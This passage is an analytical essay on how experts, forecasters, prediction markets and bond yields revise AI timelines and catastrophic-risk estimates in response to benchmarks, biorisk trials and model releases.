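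They agreed that they would learn much less from a similar result on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks. Many already expected AI to reach the top of that benchmark by 2027, so they had presumably allowed for it in their forecasts.

#### Why risk estimates may move less than timelines

Results from the ninth LEAP wave are another reason to expect estimates of catastrophe to change little. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. For 2050, the median expert estimate was 1% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, 5% if it progressed rapidly, and 2% overall.

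Suppose one panelist holds all three of these views and considers only those two scenarios. She must give rapid progress about a 25% chance, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. If a paper on AI capabilities then persuades her to raise that chance to 50%, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe rises from 2% to 3%. A change of one percentage point is easily lost when people give round numbers, even though her probability of rapid progress has doubled.

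A paper about safety could change her estimate more, because it could change how dangerous she thinks rapid progress would be. If it raised her estimate of that danger from 5% to 10%, her overall estimate would go from 2% to just over 3%, even if she expected AI to improve at the same rate as before. The institute hasn't yet repeated these questions, so nobody knows how the panel's answers change in practice.

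### Should a missed forecast change anyone's mind?

Small revisions are a problem only if forecasters had good reason to make larger ones. Checking their earlier predictions is one way to judge this. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
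| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts, so AI passed that mark in 2025, as the median forecaster had predicted.

Epoch's reviewer was puzzled by the result on SWE-bench Verified, because the forecasters' arguments for a higher score had seemed sound. Perhaps models still struggled with some of the problems, or the difference was chance. He didn't think forecasters as a group should update much on it. That is reasonable for a 7-point miss in the opposite direction from most of the others. But his argument doesn't apply to the 20-point miss on Cybench, which he attributed partly to people not extending existing trends.

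The forecasters in this survey were also unusual in that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. People who already expected fast progress had less reason to change their forecasts when they saw it.

LEAP's experts had more reason to revise their forecasts. In a survey wave in late 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and cited a September 2025 paper in which experts and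 superforecasters had underestimated AI on three other benchmarks.

The programming score is imprecise because, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get at least five right about one time in 20. But panelists were forecasting the best score by any model, and a good forecast should have allowed for the fact that, with many models taking the test, a lucky high score was quite likely.

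FrontierMath allows a closer comparison because both groups forecast what the best score would be at the end of 2025. That summer, the median LEAP expert predicted 31%, about 10 points too low. The AI Digest forecasters had made their nearly perfect prediction several months earlier, but they may have had a more encouraging starting point. OpenAI's o3 model had a reported score of 24%, while LEAP's panelists saw a best score of 19% from Epoch's tests.

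However, the LEAP experts also gave ranges, and the median expert put a 25% chance on a score above 41.3%. The actual result therefore fell just inside the middle half of a typical expert's range. An expert with that range should have been only mildly surprised, and one such result would justify a modest revision. The case for a larger revision is stronger when results on several benchmarks in a row exceed the median forecast, because well-calibrated median forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low.

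Even then, it isn't obvious how far an expert should revise her forecast of AI's impact in 2040. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects AI to take decades longer because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing everything people can, not because he predicts lower scores. Someone who shares his view could be wrong about every benchmark in the table and still have little reason to change a forecast about society.

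Evidence from the real economy should influence such a person more. The AI Digest forecasters already expected AI to transform the world soon, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it within a year. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that even with the right one, the growth rates many forecasters used would have given at most about $19 billion.

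## How far do AI forecasts move in response to a named study?

Most of the surveys described so far covered AI in general and were not designed around a particular paper. Two surveys on AI and biological risk come closer. In both, researchers asked people how certain results would change their estimates, and in one they surveyed the same people again after a result was in.

### A revision predicted in advance

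For a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. Participants then gave forecasts conditional on AI reaching various capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

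Most participants didn't expect an AI model to match such a team until after 2030. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own conditional forecasts, their estimates of the risk should have risen about fivefold.

An expert who estimates the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the result can consistently give the result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If she gives it a 10% chance, her estimate of the risk without the result must be about 0.17%.

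An expert may not make the revision that her conditional forecast implies. When AI passes a test years earlier than she expected, she may decide that the test was easier than she had thought and keep her estimate of the risk the same.

The institute's summary reports no second round with the same people. The next best evidence comes from a different group, which the institute surveyed after Active Site, a nonprofit, approached it in August 2025 about a trial of AI assistance. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group's median estimate for 2028 was again about 0.3%, although the o3 result was several months old and the question was slightly broader, also counting an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage.

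The second group had a larger share of superforecasters, and some members may not have heard about o3, so the comparison can't show what the first group would have said. But if the test result had raised informed opinion to anywhere near 1.5%, the second survey should show some sign of it.

### The same forecasters before and after a trial

In Active Site's trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

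The result surprised most of the forecasters, whose median predictions had been 27% with AI and 12% without. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. The table shows how they changed their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. The last column is the first minus the second.

| | All 65 | The 15 who had best predicted the trial | The other 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
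| Lowered their estimate | 26 | 6 | 20 |
| Left it unchanged | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Raised it | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Median before | 0.3% | 0.18% | |
| Median after | 0.2% | 0.10% | |

Of the 35 people in the matched panel who changed their estimates, 26 lowered them. If each person had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

It's harder to say how much of the shift the trial caused, because nobody surveyed a comparison group that hadn't heard the result, and the forecasters had seen each other's estimates by the second survey. Parry and colleagues found that estimates had moved closer together, but either the result or seeing each other's estimates could have caused that.

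If surprise at the trial drove the revisions, the 15 forecasters who had predicted its result most accurately should have revised least. Yet 40% of them lowered their estimates, the same share as among the other 50. With only 15 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that something besides surprise influenced the revisions, perhaps the other forecasters' numbers.

The small size of the revision is easier to defend. A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the 77 people with AI, but there were only four, so the forecasters had been far too optimistic about novices. The trial gave much weaker evidence about whether AI helps. The median predictions implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated a factor of about 1.4, again with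 wide uncertainty. The participants also used models from mid-2025, while the risk question was about 2028. Given this evidence, a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% seems reasonable.

The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The experts in the earlier study had given 1.5% if AI reached a certain score on a troubleshooting test. Such a score is surely weaker evidence of danger than a fivefold gain in a real laboratory. The two studies surveyed different people, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat either conditional forecast as a precise prediction of how experts will react.

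### Two forecasters who list their reasons

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives revised forecasts, with reasons, from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, and define its arrival as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

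Kokotajlo and Lifland's model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until the horizon reached a length that each forecaster considered sufficient. Both switched to METR's revised set of tests and added newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

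Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required from three years of human work to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The gap between the data and his requirement therefore shrank both because the data changed and because he lowered the requirement.

A rough calculation can separate the two. The table shows how many months it would take to meet each requirement if the 80% time horizon starts at 70 minutes, about METR's value for Opus 4.6, and doubles at a steady rate. It counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

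| 80% time horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 | 49 |
| One year | 59 | 43 |

Together, the two changes shorten the forecast timeline by 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for six of those months (24%) if the doubling time is changed first, and nine (36%) if the requirement is changed first. These shares may differ in the group's full model, which allows progress to speed up.

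Comparing Kokotajlo's revision with Lifland's gives a similar result. Counting from April 2026, the time until Lifland's median date shrank by about 28%, while the time until Kokotajlo's shrank by about 39%. If Kokotajlo's had also shrunk by 28%, his median would have moved about a year earlier instead of nearly a year and a half. The remaining five months or so would come from his lower requirement and slightly faster doubling time.

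Part of the shift attributed to the data came from a change in how AI was tested, rather than from new AI systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. The trend was steeper with the new tasks. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

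Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, through its measured time horizon and through his lower requirement. That makes sense if he learned something from using the model that METR's tests didn't measure, but otherwise he counted the same evidence twice.

### Did METR's correction move anyone back?

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an extra term had made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6 was added to the chart on 20 February, according to the update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so its uncorrected score was public for 11 days.

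The April update doesn't mention the correction, and neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland reported a later date because of it. They had little reason to, because if the time horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays the forecast by less than six weeks. Kokotajlo also states his requirement as an 80% time horizon, and the mistake had generally made 80% horizons too short, so the correction was, if anything, a reason for him to expect an automated coder slightly sooner.

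Other uncertainties in the measurements are larger. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, or four months either way at Kokotajlo's doubling time. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complains that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

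By August, the forecasters had largely changed methods. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. One of the forecasters had already written, in the discussion below *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend.

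In a simple version of the new method, Kokotajlo starts with an uplift of 2. He assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20. Reaching 20 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the same calculation to two other starting values he considered.

| Starting uplift | Where it comes from | Automated coder arrives |
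|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

Kokotajlo decided how far to trust each study before using it in his forecast. He treated the low end of METR's result only as a rough lower bound because METR itself thought its numbers were too low, since people who found AI useful had been less willing to join the study. If he had taken the low end at face value, the simple method would have given a date almost two years later. He also thought Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

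The overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all implied nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But the forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. If a forecast stays the same after its main evidence has changed, it may be robust, or the forecaster may have fitted the new evidence to the old answer.

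Between April and August, the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. It hadn't been clear about this before, so a shift of a month or two between the updates means very little.

### Paying people to change your mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prize money for essays that changed its own forecasts about AI. The fund put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, at 15%. An essay that moved that estimate below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000.

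Those thresholds weren't extreme in Bayesian terms. Moving from 15% to 35% takes a likelihood ratio of about 3, and moving from 15% down to 7% takes about 2.3 in the other direction. The Future Fund had published its probabilities before anyone wrote an essay, so a later change would have been easy to see. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the deadline for entries, and the contest ended without a result.

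Open Philanthropy, another funder, ran a similar contest in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six essays. Its judges said they didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries, and that they liked some entries for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected. The announcement didn't include the judges' probabilities from before and after they read the essays, so the prizes don't show whether any essay changed a forecast.

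A similar problem affects an exercise based on a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into premises and gave each a probability. His overall estimate was about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment read the report and gave their own probabilities. Their median estimate for the catastrophe was around 1%.

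Even after reading a long, careful argument, the superforecasters didn't come to share Carlsmith's estimate. We can't tell whether the argument moved them at all without their estimates from before they read it. The nearest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. But existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so the higher estimate from the superforecasters who read the argument may just reflect the broader question.

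### Metaculus dates around model releases

The forecasting platform Metaculus has daily forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. One of its questions asks when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests, including a Turing test and some robotics. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi used this question to classify 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. For each release, they compared the median answer 15 trading days before with the median 15 trading days after.

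The expected date moved earlier around the time of 17 major releases and later around the time of 13. If a coin toss decided the direction each time, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time, so the forecast didn't reliably move earlier when a major model was released. The date can move later when a new model disappoints people who expected more, and the median also moves for unrelated reasons. Andrews and Farboodi used these shifts to sort the releases and didn't test whether the releases had caused the shifts.

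The timing is also less precise than daily data might suggest. Each comparison covers about six weeks, and 16 of the 30 release dates were in 2025, so the average trading day that year fell within about two of these periods. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so a change in the forecast can't be attributed to one release rather than the other.

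Papers also overlap with other events that could move forecasts. METR's time-horizon paper and *AI 2027* both came out within three weeks of Google's release of Gemini 2.5 on 25 March 2025, so any change in the Metaculus date during those weeks could have come from the paper, the scenario, the model or something else. Measuring over a shorter period might not help, because Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus users to react more slowly than financial markets.

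The same release can be good news on one forecasting question and bad news on another. Andrews and Farboodi found signs that the 13 releases followed by later forecast dates were still good news on other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. Someone could reasonably conclude from a new model that the robotics test will take longer to pass but that human-level AI by 2040 is more likely.

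### What bond yields can add

In one of the winning essays in Open Philanthropy's contest, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow proposed inferring investors' AI forecasts from interest rates. Investors have less reason to save now if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, so lenders should demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for such changes in US government bond yields around the same 30 releases. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with an average fall of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall was statistically significant only around the 17 releases where the Metaculus date had moved earlier.

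To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of placebo dates from the same years. Few sets showed a fall as large as the one around the 17 real releases. Corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the *p*-value was 0.007 over periods of 15 trading days on each side of a release and 0.04 over 30. A second test, which does not assume that release dates are random, gave *p*-values of 0.03 and 0.12 for the same periods.

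Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields fell more when the Metaculus date moved earlier by a larger amount, because a significant result for one group and none for the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Yields did fall more over the shorter periods, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for ten-year bonds. Over the longer periods, the correlation was only 0.15 and no longer significant.

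Other news could still explain some of the pattern. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4, and the US announced tariffs in April 2025, between two other releases. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but the result was no longer significant when some combinations of two or three were left out. The falls remained significant for long-term bonds when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

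Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release, so investors may have learned something before the release date. Leaks may explain this, since some outsiders get early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, though yields usually began to fall earlier than that.

The direction of the change in yields is the larger puzzle, because yields should have risen if investors had come to expect either an economic boom or a disaster. In a simple economic model, the average change after a release would mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It seems strange for good news about AI progress to have either effect. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people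 who save much of their income in safe bonds, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

The effects also look too large when added up. Björkegren (2025) used an earlier version of the study to calculate, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, that the releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was around 4.25%. He then examined 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the effect was roughly zero.

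If bonds were reacting to AI progress in general, releases of open and closed models should have moved yields in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from the technology, or that the release dates may coincide with other market movements. He also found no meaningful difference between releases where the Metaculus date moved earlier and those where it moved later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The two studies used different lists of models, and both samples are small.

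Neither study examined papers, and it would be hard to detect a single paper's effect with the method. Suppose yields typically move by 0.35 percentage points over six weeks for other reasons. Averaging over dozens of releases can reveal an effect of 0.1 points, but after one paper an effect that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary market movement.
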